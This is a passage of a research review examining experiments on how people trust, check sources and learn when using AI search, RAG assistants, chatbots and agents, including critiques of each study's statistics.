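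Li and Aral found that people trusted AI search only 0.04 points less than traditional search. That difference could easily be due to chance, although their abstract says that people trust AI search less. The difference in willingness to share is better supported. People may hesitate to pass on a text they know AI wrote, even if they trust it about as much as they would otherwise. These results don't contradict the higher trust in ChatGPT that Sun and colleagues found, because Sun's participants read different information from each tool, while Li and Aral changed only the label and layout.

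Links raised trust by about a tenth of a point, a small effect but consistent with the idea that they reassure people. To test whether the quality of the links mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points (p = 0.41), and the estimate is precise enough to make a fall of much more than 0.05 unlikely. Because the text stayed the same and the other links still worked, the result shows only that people didn't notice or didn't mind one bad link, not that they would trust an answer whose links were all invented.

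In a clearer example, Google's own answer about policies to fight inflation mistakenly recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, citing an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in only three of the nine answers, including this one.

Li and Aral highlighted the answers by hand, using green for statements that a valid reference supported and orange for claims that conflicted with evidence online. They conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether confidence is high or low, but nobody saw answers with only green. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the averages imply that orange alone lowered trust by roughly 0.33 points, while the two colours together left it almost unchanged. The drop isn't a failure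 of highlighting, because a warning about doubtful claims should lower trust in them.

The explanation described how Google's AI search works and listed its strengths and weaknesses. It had no effect on trust on average, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The helpfulness figures affected trust more, even though the researchers had generated them at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%.

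### Trusting, sharing and checking

Willingness to share is closer to behaviour than a trust rating, but participants only stated an intention and did not have to send anything to a friend. Li and Aral also recorded clicks and time. People who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per page and stayed about six seconds longer than those who saw plain AI answers. The extra time came mostly in the first three answers and then faded.

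The click count included clicks on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. People in the snippet group made 0.57 fewer clicks than those who saw plain AI answers. Neither group had any links, so this difference was unrelated to checking sources, yet it was larger than the increase that came with links.

Li and Aral also report that people who trust AI answers more spend less time on them. Each additional point of trust was associated with about one second less on pages where people spent around 50 seconds. Trust accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in time, so a person's trust is a very weak indicator of how carefully they read.

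A slightly larger experiment suggests that these effects on trust may not last once people get feedback. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different indicators of its sources or confidence. The indicators slightly affected first impressions, but this effect disappeared when people learned whether the response was right. People were sceptical of medical responses whichever indicator they saw. In ordinary searches, though, people often never find out whether an answer was right, so they may have to rely on first impressions.

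### A scientific or a friendly assistant

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, tried to get people to open more links by changing the assistant's manner. In July 2025, 57 people went through a simulated conversation with a RAG assistant about coffee and heart health. They pressed a button to send each of three ready-made questions. The researchers had generated the replies with retrieval and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then edited them.

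One version of the assistant used technical terms and statistics, and the other used emojis and jokes. In both versions, one of the three replies contained a factual error. Each reply linked to two pages with accurate information, so participants could catch the error, but 38 of the 57 (67%) opened no links.

The assistant's manner did not by itself predict how many different links people opened. People with the friendly version loaded the source pages more often (p = 0.007), but that result is fragile. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, while most never loaded one. The analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its mean after accounting for differences between people. The raw variance was 16 times the mean, which suggests that the p-values are too small. The model also estimated 18 coefficients from only 57 people.

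The same caution applies to the results for health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. The literacy groups had only 17 to 22 people each, and the researchers then split them between the two versions. People with low health literacy opened links more often with the scientific version, while those with high health literacy opened them more often with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the first group may have found the technical language hard to follow and so looked for more information. This would fit Tankelevitch and colleagues' point that people think less about information that is easy to process.

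Neither version made a significant difference to agreement with the assistant, accuracy, trust or satisfaction. Average trust was above the midpoint of the scale with both versions, despite the error. One participant was satisfied because the assistant "pasted source links, however, I did not double check it". Another said they used chatbots to get information in one place and would go to Google for web pages.

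Written explanations also showed that measuring reliance as agreement with the assistant can miss cases of reliance. One participant believed the assistant's false statement that the risk to the heart rises above 600 mg of caffeine, but still answered a question about 500 mg correctly because they reasoned that 500 mg was close to 600 mg. The scoring counts this as rejecting the assistant's error, although the participant had accepted it.

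### Four ways to display the same sources

The layout of the sources had a clearer effect than the assistant's manner. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. Everyone used a RAG assistant based on Perplexity's sonar-pro model, with one of four displays. The table gives averages per person. A "card" holds a source's title, website and a short extract.

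| Display | Times the mouse passed over a card | Times people opened a source | Total time reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden until clicked | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card appears when the mouse is over a citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Cards below each answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Cards in a sidebar, level with the citations | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

A mouse will often cross cards that are always visible, so the high hover counts for the last two displays don't mean that people made 26 or 33 checks. The figures for opening sources are more informative. People opened the most sources when the list was hidden, perhaps because they had to click on a citation to see what it referred to. They opened the fewest with pop-up cards, which let them read an extract without leaving the answer. An extract may be enough to confirm a date, but it is unlikely to show whether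 a study supports a broad claim about health care.

Participants probably used sources more than they would at home, because they had to send at least four messages and cite at least four sources, and they first watched a video on how to use the citations. About 61% stopped right after the fourth message. With the pop-up cards, people put an average of 5.4 citations in their essays but opened a source only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most sources without opening them.

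The display had no significant effect on trust. Since every group saw sources, the experiment doesn't show what would happen without them.

He and Liu also had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. When the assistant gave few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than those with the hidden list, but with many citations they scored higher. On the score for combining several sources, the estimated effect of the sidebar was −1.53 plus 0.07 for each citation, so the estimated scores for the two displays are equal at about 22 citations. The assistant showed an average of about 26. The researchers randomly assigned the display but not the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked and how long they continued. The reversal may therefore reflect differences between people as well as the benefit of the sidebar.

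### With the document on the same screen

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants had the manual open on one side of the screen and a RAG assistant on the other, and they earned a bonus for correct answers. The assistant retrieved five passages for each request and displayed them with its answer. It ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

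After each question, participants reported how they had found the answer. They used only the assistant for 66% of answers, both the assistant and the manual for 25%, only the manual for 7%, and neither for 2%. For some of the 66%, they may also have read the passages next to the assistant's answer, but they had no separate way to report this.

People working with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone, whichever model it used (p < 0.001 for each). To test the assistant alone, the researchers gave it each question once, exactly as worded. Participants usually started by pasting in the question too, but they could try again if the reply looked poor, splitting the question into parts or adding context, sometimes including passages they had found in the manual. Their advantage may therefore come partly from asking several times, which a program could also do. Froma and colleagues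 suggest testing this with several small models.

The experiment had no group that used only the manual, so it doesn't show whether the assistant made people more accurate or faster than they would have been without it.

Participants did worst on a question about how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle, which is twice the time needed to face the other way. Even when the information mentioned 360 degrees, people often missed the mismatch. The manual would have confirmed the assistant's figure, because it was correct for a full circle. To catch this kind of error, people have to compare the answer with their question as well as with the source.

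Ratings of the assistant didn't follow accuracy closely either. Participants were least accurate with the smallest model and about equally accurate with the other two. But when asked whether they could rely on the assistant, they rated the smallest model 3.8 out of 5, the middle one 3.4 and the largest 4.2. Only the difference in ratings between the middle and largest models was significant.

### Prompts to stop and think

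Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, tested interrupting people with prompts instead of changing how the sources looked. They gave 40 university students up to 25 minutes to research how advances in AI affect education, using the RAG assistant Perplexity and taking notes. Half the students received prompts such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" One type of prompt told students to explore Perplexity's sources or ask follow-up questions if they didn't fully understand something.

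A researcher watching the student's screen sent the prompts, which appeared to come from the software. This Wizard-of-Oz method lets researchers test a feature before building it. An automatic version might send prompts at worse moments, and some students already found that the prompts interrupted their thinking.

Students with prompts asked about more topics than students without them (4.9 against 2.6, p = 0.006). More of them also pursued an idea with follow-up questions (80% against 50%). Singh and colleagues report p = 0.047 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.10. Students with prompts opened an average of 3.75 sources, compared with 2.75 for those without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.144). With 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect on opening sources.

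Without prompts, 6 of the 20 students finished within ten minutes, and four of those six had entered only the assigned topic. With prompts, only one student finished that early. This student saw no need to open a source because the answer was so general that it "looked more truthful than misinformation". Another student, prompted to summarise what they had learned, first asked Perplexity for a summary.

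### Which designs changed checking

The designs that changed what people did either altered the steps needed to see a source or interrupted the search. He and Liu's displays changed how often people opened sources, and Singh and colleagues' prompts changed how widely people searched. Trust did not differ significantly between He and Liu's displays, and Singh and colleagues did not measure trust. Changing the assistant's manner may have affected how often people returned to source pages, but the evidence is weak.

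In Li and Aral's experiment, links, orange highlighting and helpfulness figures changed how much trust people reported, but there was no clear evidence that they checked more. People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each answer. In Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment, coloured numbers led people to ask more questions, but Li and Aral's participants had no chatbot to ask. The highlighting group also had no links to open, so the highlighting could not have led them to do much checking.

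None of these experiments shows that a design made people open more sources and, as a result, accept fewer wrong answers. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), which tested a data analysis chatbot in two online experiments. The chatbot's citations gave people access to the steps and results of the analysis in a floating window. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those with citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Calibrated trust requires this pattern, whereas ordinary links raised trust even in Google's mistaken answer about inflation. The window showed the results that a claim described, so people had little to read to check it. A web page is usually longer and may itself be wrong.

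## Studies of learning and the effort that AI saves

When people search the web to learn, some of the work can help them learn, such as working out why two websites disagree about protein, and some is only a nuisance, such as closing advertisements. An AI assistant takes over both kinds of work. If it mainly removes the nuisance, people should learn as much as before with less effort. If it also does the comparing and explaining for them, they should find the task easier but learn less from it.

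Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, divides mental effort in a similar way. Extraneous load comes from how material reaches the learner, such as a list of results that mixes useful pages with useless ones. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the subject, and is lower for people who already know something about it. Germane load is the effort of connecting facts into an understanding. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork add that some obstacles are "desirable difficulties", because they make people process and recall material more actively. Too many obstacles still overwhelm a learner.

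### Advice about sunscreen

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, measured all three kinds of load. In spring 2023 they randomly assigned 91 students at a German university to Google or to ChatGPT, which was then a plain chatbot running on GPT-3.5. The students had exactly 20 minutes to find out whether a fictional friend should worry about mineral nanoparticles in sunscreen. They rated their load, then wrote a reasoned recommendation without access to notes, web pages or the chat.

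| Average | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous load, 1 to 7 | 3.96 | 3.00 |
| Intrinsic load, 1 to 7 | 4.43 | 3.16 |
| Germane load, 1 to 7 | 4.79 | 3.14 |
| Relevant points in the recommendation, 0 to 7 | 1.87 | 1.20 |

All four differences were significant, and germane load differed the most of the types of load. The recommendation score counts how many of seven points a student mentioned, and nobody mentioned more than four. One point, for example, was that sprays are risky because people can inhale the particles. The students' conclusions were not significantly more alike with ChatGPT than with Google. Of the 44 people who used ChatGPT, 28 recommended the sunscreen, compared with 24 of the 47 who used Google.

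In an exploratory analysis, the difference in germane load statistically accounted for the difference in the recommendations. This fits the idea that ChatGPT spared the students effort they would have learned from. But the researchers did not vary germane load, and students who had found more points may have reported more effort because they had more to connect. The questionnaire may also have mixed productive effort with confusion, since the example item for germane load is about whether it was difficult to connect the central content, and a student who was lost would also agree with that.

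The study also fixed the time at 20 minutes. Stadler and colleagues note that people with ChatGPT may have needed much less, in which case some of them probably sat idle or lost focus. The result might differ if people could stop when they felt ready, though it's hard to see why stopping earlier would help them learn more.

### The same facts in two forms

Stadler's students read different material depending on their tool, so those who used ChatGPT may have had fewer points to remember. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, addressed this objection in a much larger set of seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 people. They argue that people who learn from a model's summary don't find and combine the sources themselves, and so develop shallower knowledge than people who search the web, even when the core facts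 are the same.

In the early experiments, participants looked something up and imagined advising a friend about it. The researchers judged participants' depth of knowledge from their own reports, ratings by human judges and software that analysed the text. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes a test with 1,501 readers who did not know which tool the writers had used. The readers found advice based on a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it.

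The pattern held when ChatGPT linked to its sources, as a RAG assistant does. About 800 people took part in that experiment, and only about one in four opened a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. People who don't open the links still skip the work of comparing sources.

With so many participants, chance is a much smaller worry than in most of this research. But a very large sample can make even a small difference statistically significant, so the p-values alone don't show how much shallower the knowledge was. People who used a language model also felt less invested in their advice, so they may have written less because they cared less, even if they knew just as much. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Later experiments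 gave the same result with topics that mattered to participants personally, so lack of interest is less likely to explain the whole effect.

Kim, Sorathiya and colleagues (2026), in *Changing the Optics*, also kept the content constant, but with only ten computer science students. Five read a tutorial on biology software, and five put questions to a Llama 3.3 RAG assistant that drew on the same tutorial. Average NASA-TLX scores were at least 20 points lower with the assistant. Three of the five readers built their answers around the central problem of choosing the right method, compared with one of the five who used the assistant. Most of the assistant's users kept getting general replies, and only someone who repeatedly narrowed the question got replies specific enough for the task. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the study shows that learners who question an assistant instead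 of reading may need to know enough about the subject to ask for the part that matters.

### Eight days of learning about nutrition

Mittal and colleagues followed people for longer and in their own surroundings. They recruited 80 people online who had some knowledge of nutrition and meal planning, and randomly assigned half to ChatGPT and half to Google. It is unclear whether ChatGPT searched the web for its answers. The Google group added "-ai" to each query to remove Google's AI summaries.

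Every morning for eight days, participants received a subtopic, such as macronutrients or eating well while travelling. They spent at least ten minutes learning about it with their assigned tool and then wrote an entry about how they had searched. The researchers coded the entries from the second day onwards. The table shows the share of entries that mentioned each behaviour.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT, 98 entries | Google, 140 entries |
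|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow question, often a personal one | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed without a specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Chose information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checked against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Took away facts or principles | 66% | 97% |
| Took away a product, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Finished dissatisfied | 12% | 11% |

The entries are not independent, because each person wrote about seven. The 3% for checking represents three entries, two by the same person. Still, people using Google described checking 27 times, although they had more opportunity to check because a results page shows other sources. People also took away different information, which is just as relevant to learning. One person asked ChatGPT how much of each macronutrient a balanced meal needs and received a meal plan and an offer of a grocery list. Another asked Google a similar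 question and found a dietitian's blog that gave the recommended ranges.

At the end, everyone took a test with nine multiple-choice and four open questions, apparently worth 17 points in total. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 and the Google group 12.86 (p = 0.069). The p-value matches a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test gives about 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.4 points in ChatGPT's favour to 2.9 points in Google's. Mittal and colleagues say that the difference was not significant, but they still write in the abstract that the ChatGPT group had worse learning outcomes on average.

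Two of the multiple-choice questions did show significant differences. On interpreting a nutrition label, 57% of the ChatGPT group answered correctly, compared with 95% of the Google group, although the groups had scored about the same before the study (64% and 62%). People using ChatGPT had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label, and some fetched packets from the pantry. On comparing animal and plant protein, 21% of the ChatGPT group and 57% of the Google group answered correctly, and diary entries mentioned that ChatGPT suggested meat by default. These explanations are specific and believable, but the researchers tested all nine questions, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons (for the label question, p = 0.01 × 9 = 0.09).

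### Who stayed until the end

Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT finished the study, compared with 21 of the 40 assigned to Google. Random assignment made the original groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the finishers were. Among the finishers, 57% of the ChatGPT group and 76% of the Google group had a university or college education, and this difference might by itself affect test scores.

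Dropout could distort the result in either direction. If people who struggled with ChatGPT gave up, those who stayed were the more successful ones and the true gap is larger. Mittal and colleagues see the dropout as consistent with a worse experience of ChatGPT. But those who left voluntarily mentioned the diary, the screenshots and the length of the study, and the researchers removed others for poor entries. Keen learners may also have stayed with Google because they enjoyed choosing their own sources, and would have left if assigned to ChatGPT, in which case the true gap is smaller.

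A rough calculation shows how strong this last effect would have to be. Suppose the tool made no difference to learning, and the seven extra finishers in the Google group were keen learners of this kind. The other 14 would then average 11.62, the same as the ChatGPT group, and the seven would have to average:

(21 × 12.86 − 14 × 11.62) / 7 = 15.3 points out of 17

Dropout alone would need to be very selective to explain the gap, but dropout and chance together could easily produce it. The study is better evidence about how people search with each tool than about how much they learn.

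### The work of staying in control

The diaries also describe effort that a results page seldom requires. Some people who asked about the science of nutrition had to steer the conversation away from diets or decline a meal plan they had not asked for. One person asked how to lose weight and repeatedly got advice on gaining muscle as well. Another received two answers in an unfamiliar layout and wrote that "it made me second-guess my query".

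Mittal and colleagues conclude that their ChatGPT group experienced greater metacognitive load because its members had less control over what they read. A reader who dislikes one source on a results page can open another, while a ChatGPT user who wants something different mainly has to reword the request and can't predict what the new wording will produce.

That conclusion is an interpretation of what people wrote, since no questionnaire measured metacognitive load. About equal shares of entries in the two groups ended in dissatisfaction. People can also get lost among search results, and the researchers did not compare how much effort people spent steering in each group. The examples show that steering a chatbot takes work, but not that it takes more work than steering a search.

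### Brain activity during essay writing

In the much-discussed study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brain activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG). hellogreg's blog post *LLMs reduce creative cognition and prevent learning* gives the sample as 54 people over four months, which would mean about 18 in each group. In a later session, people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it.

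*Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study's finding that participants who used ChatGPT had more trouble quoting from their own essays and made more mistakes when they did. Their EEG recordings also suggested lower engagement than in the other two groups. Marois and colleagues find it difficult to draw conclusions from these results because the original paper doesn't fully describe the questions participants answered and concentrates on direct quotations. Someone who pasted a sentence into an essay instead of composing it may be unable to quote it but still understand the topic.

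The EEG result is even further from a measure of learning. Electrodes pick up the combined activity of many nerve cells, and researchers estimate connectivity from how closely the signals at different places vary together. Lower connectivity can mean that people were less absorbed, that the task was easier, or that they were doing something else. People writing without help have to recall facts and compose sentences, while those with ChatGPT can read and edit, so we should expect their brain activity to differ.

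A muscle sensor would likewise record less activity in someone taking the lift than in someone climbing the stairs, but this would not show that the lift had damaged their legs. To find out, a researcher would have to know how well each person could climb beforehand and test both on the stairs later. The later session without ChatGPT is closer to such a test, but it compares small groups, and it compares them on essay writing rather than on what they know. The blog post's claim that AI users "basically disabled parts of their brain" goes far beyond what an EEG can establish.

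### When people can chat and search

Marois and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Ju that measured learning more directly. People read an article, summarised it and answered questions about it from memory. Those who had AI help to write the summary recalled 25.1% less than those who worked alone. Those who instead had an AI guide their reading recalled 12% less.

In their own experiment, Marois and colleagues had participants write 12 short answers to questions such as what threatens sea turtles. One group used the web without AI. The other used a plain chatbot running on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and could check its answers on the web. About half an hour later, everyone took a surprise memory test on the same topics. The analysis covers 56 people.

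People who used the chatbot reported less effort than the web group (2.2 against 2.8 out of 5) and lower mental demand (4.4 against 5.7 out of 10). They sent fewer requests, pasted in the question more often (33% against 14%) and opened fewer websites per question (0.6 against 1.5). The two groups' answers were about equally good. The chatbot group scored 43.3% on the memory test and the web group scored 50.6%, but this difference was not significant.

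Marois and colleagues suggest that learning depends more on how people use a tool than on which tool they use. The similar memory scores are weak support for this, because the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15 points or more, twice the one observed. They caution against treating the groups as equivalent. They also left the NASA-TLX frustration item out of their analysis, so the lower ratings they report are even weaker evidence than usual about metacognitive load.

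Within the chatbot group, the 17 people who checked at least one answer on the web scored 51.2% on the memory test, about the same as the web group, while the ten who never checked scored 29.8%. Checking may have helped people remember because they read the material again in different words. But conscientious people may both check more and remember more, and the researchers did not assign anyone to check. An experiment that required half the group to check every answer would separate the two explanations.

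In Yang, Urgo and colleagues' *Search+Chat* (2025), chat came out ahead. Forty undergraduates had 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half used web search alone, and the other half had the same search engine with a chat beside it, which ran on GPT-3.5 and retrieved nothing. They took an 18-question test before the task, straight after it and a week later. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each person achieved:

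Normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Gain was measured as the rise in a person's score divided by the number of questions they had first missed, so someone who went from 9 correct answers to 13, having missed 9, gained 0.44. Immediately after the task, the median gain was 0.47 with the chat and 0.26 without it (p = 0.067). A week later, the medians were 0.38 and 0.17 (p = 0.208). Yang and colleagues describe the difference as less pronounced after a week, but the gap between the medians was 0.21 both times, and with 20 people in each group, the higher p-value is poor evidence that the advantage had faded. The advantage was not firmly established at either time. The chat group also started with a lower median score (50% against 61%), so the questions they had missed may have been easier to learn.

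People with the chat opened about half as many search results as the other group and spent 13 minutes reading web pages, compared with the other group's 21. But both groups rated the difficulty of the task, and their own planning and self-monitoring, about the same. People with the chat trusted its information less than information from web search (5 against 6.5 out of 7). They mostly used it to get explanations, examples and simpler wording, and to test their own ideas with questions such as whether movement stops in diffusion. A student who asks this has already formed a hypothesis, which is much closer to germane effort than asking for a finished answer. The topic, osmosis, is settled textbook science, so it suited a chatbot with no retrieval.

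### Less effort, more control and weaker learning

These results conflict only if effort is a single quantity. The invented figures below divide up a session in which someone learns about nutrition.

| Minutes spent | Results page | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and opening pages | 10 | 1 |
| Reading, comparing and working things out | 14 | 6 |
| Steering the system and judging its answers | 3 | 7 |
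| Total | 27 | 14 |

The total falls by almost half, so this person would reasonably report less effort. The work of control more than doubles, which could explain why some of Mittal's participants were frustrated. The time spent working things out falls from 14 minutes to 6, so the person may learn less. A single workload score does not show these last two changes.

*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) measured some of these parts separately. The study randomly assigned 96 students to use ChatGPT with GPT-5.3, Bing without AI answers, or both, and told all of them to check important claims. Students with only ChatGPT could not open outside web pages. The students completed a task about after-sales rules for online shops, then immediately did a second, similar task. All ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the second task was scored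 out of 100.

| Average | ChatGPT only | Bing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall cognitive load | 3.21 | 3.91 | 3.48 |
| Effort of checking | 3.12 | 3.76 | 4.01 |
| Monitoring of one's own thinking | 3.35 | 3.71 | 4.02 |
| Trust | 4.18 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| Second task | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both tools reported a lower overall load than those with Bing, but they monitored their own thinking more and put at least as much effort into checking. Overall load can therefore fall while the effort of monitoring and checking rises.

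People who had only ChatGPT reported the least monitoring, which seems to contradict Mittal and colleagues. But people may monitor fluent answers less than they should. They find the chatbot tiring when they try to keep control and easy when they don't.

The scores on Ma's second task don't show that students with both tools had learned more. They kept their tools during the task, and the marking rewarded good sources, which students with only ChatGPT had little means to provide.

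In a mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues summarise, nearly 1,000 students practised problems with ChatGPT, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better during practice than the group without AI. In a later exam without AI or notes, the students who had used ordinary ChatGPT did worst, while those who had received hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI. The hints saved students some effort but left them to find the solution. The experiment studied mathematics practice rather than web search, but it isolates the mechanism better than any of the search studies do.

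Averages across many studies are more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* reports that four 2025 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) generally found moderate to large benefits for achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids built on language models and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations in theoretical knowledge. It rates the certainty of this finding as very low and estimates that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88 standard deviations.

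Those trials mostly test whether a teaching aid improves on other ways of studying, while Stadler, Melumad and Mittal and their colleagues tested whether people learn as well from a general assistant as from searching. Both sets of results can be right, because a tool that explains and asks questions can add useful effort, while one that provides a finished meal plan can remove it, even when both use the same language model.

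## Experiments that move people from an assistant to an agent

Someone using an assistant gets an answer and then decides what to do with it, but someone delegating to an agent has to decide some things in advance, such as what the agent may do, which steps need approval and when to step in. The Lisbon traveller can ask an assistant for a hotel near a tram stop without giving more detail, because they will look through the suggestions anyway. If they use the same words to have an agent book one, the agent also chooses the price, the cancellation terms and how steep the street is.

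Few experiments have compared asking an assistant with delegating to an agent, and none appears to have tested the same people with a results page, a RAG assistant and an agent. The evidence on the whole move from search to agents therefore comes from separate studies with different people, tasks and models.

### Eight people with a RAG assistant and an agent

Zerhoudi and Granitzer's trial of UXLab, their study platform, is the most direct comparison. Eight people did one complex task with a RAG assistant and another with an agent, both running on OpenAI's service. The last column of the table was calculated from the averages and is not in their paper.

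| Average rating | RAG assistant | Agent | Change | Significant if the changes have a standard deviation below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.3 | 4.2 | +0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mental demand | 4.1 | 2.5 | −1.6 | 1.9 |
| Feeling of control | 4.5 | 3.1 | −1.4 | 1.7 |

People had less control with the agent but found it easier to use. This is probably because a RAG assistant stops after every answer, and the user has to decide what to ask next. An agent makes most of those decisions itself, which saves the user effort but leaves fewer chances to change direction.

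Zerhoudi and Granitzer did not test whether the differences in ratings were significant. With eight people, a paired difference is significant at the 5% level if the average change is more than 2.365 times its standard error (the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by √8). The changes in mental demand and control could therefore be significant even if people varied quite a lot, but the rise in trust would be significant only if people reacted more alike.

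They did test the difference in task time, but the result has a problem. They report it as t(23), where the number in brackets is the degrees of freedom. In a paired test that is the number of pairs minus one, so 23 would mean 24 pairs, while eight people supply eight pairs and 7 degrees of freedom. The statistic is:

t = average difference × √(number of pairs) / standard deviation of the differences

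With the same average difference and standard deviation, using eight pairs instead of 24 multiplies t by √(8/24), or 0.58. This lowers t to about 2.2, below the 2.365 needed for significance, and gives a p-value of about 0.06. This recalculation, which is not in the paper, assumes that the original t was calculated from 24 pairs. If Zerhoudi and Granitzer used eight pairs and only misprinted the degrees of freedom, the difference in time is significant.

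The study did not measure the accuracy of what the two systems produced, so it can't show whether trust was calibrated. People may have trusted the agent 0.9 points more because its work was better, or because they saw less of what it did. The study also did not include a search results page, and results from other experiments can't fill that gap. For example, adding the 0.9 points to ChatGPT's small lead over Google in Sun and colleagues' health study would not give the difference between Google and an agent, because their ChatGPT was a plain chatbot.

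Agents don't always make people feel less in control. *VisionClaw* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 people used an always-on assistant in smart glasses, with and without the ability to act as an agent. On average, they rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 with the agent functions and 4.7 without them, and they rated mental demand lower with the agent functions (2.8 against 4.8 out of 20). They rated control highest, at 5.7, for a third version that had the agent but wasn't always on. With an assistant that can only talk, people have to do everything by hand, which may not feel like control. Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.19), and a study of 12 people is too small to be conclusive.

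### Editing the plan and approving the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two ways to give people back some of the control they may lose when they delegate. The study had 248 participants, recruited online. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and used simulated banking and booking services, so it spent no real money. It first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight.

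The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group could only watch the agent. A second could edit the plan before the agent started, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could not edit the plan but had to approve each action, and could give feedback or replace the action. The fourth could do both. Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. The agent's original plan was flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

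For each task, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He et al. counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, everyone judged the same ones, so the share of people who trusted each plan can be calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan (no editing) | Correct result, watching only | Correct result, editing and approving |
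|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | Right | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Right | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Right | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. They trusted the currency plan about as often as the flight plan, although the currency plan never worked for them and the flight plan nearly always did. Their trust had almost no resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability.

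Being able to intervene did not improve calibrated trust in the plans, which averaged 50% or 51% in all four groups. Someone who trusted every plan would also score 50%, because half the plans were flawed. Trust in the agent on a general questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups either.

The plan score has a weakness, though, because people answered a question about the outcome and the researchers marked the answer by the quality of the plan. Someone who trusted the flawed credit card plan counted as miscalibrated, even though that plan usually worked. Trusting the right plan for Japan counted as calibrated, although the trip usually came out wrong. The scoring also helps explain the correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and calibrated trust, since people who trust nearly every plan will score well whenever the plan is good.

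A second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's trust in the execution with whether the result was correct. It averaged about 65%, again with no significant difference between those who approved the actions and those who didn't. In the currency task, the result was always wrong, but 52% of the people who only watched trusted it, as did 56% of those who approved each action but couldn't edit the plan. More experience with automatic assistants was weakly correlated with worse calibration on this measure (−0.20).

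The data in *Plan-Then-Execute* show that users misplaced their trust in agents with plausible plans. The abstract's wording, that users "can easily mistrust" these agents, is easy to misread as suspicion.

### Why a flawed plan looks right

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, logging in and conducting the foreign exchange transactions, with the purchase and the sale listed under the second as 2.1 and 2.2. The plan included everything the user had asked for, in a sensible order and with the right amounts. But the agent could carry out only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

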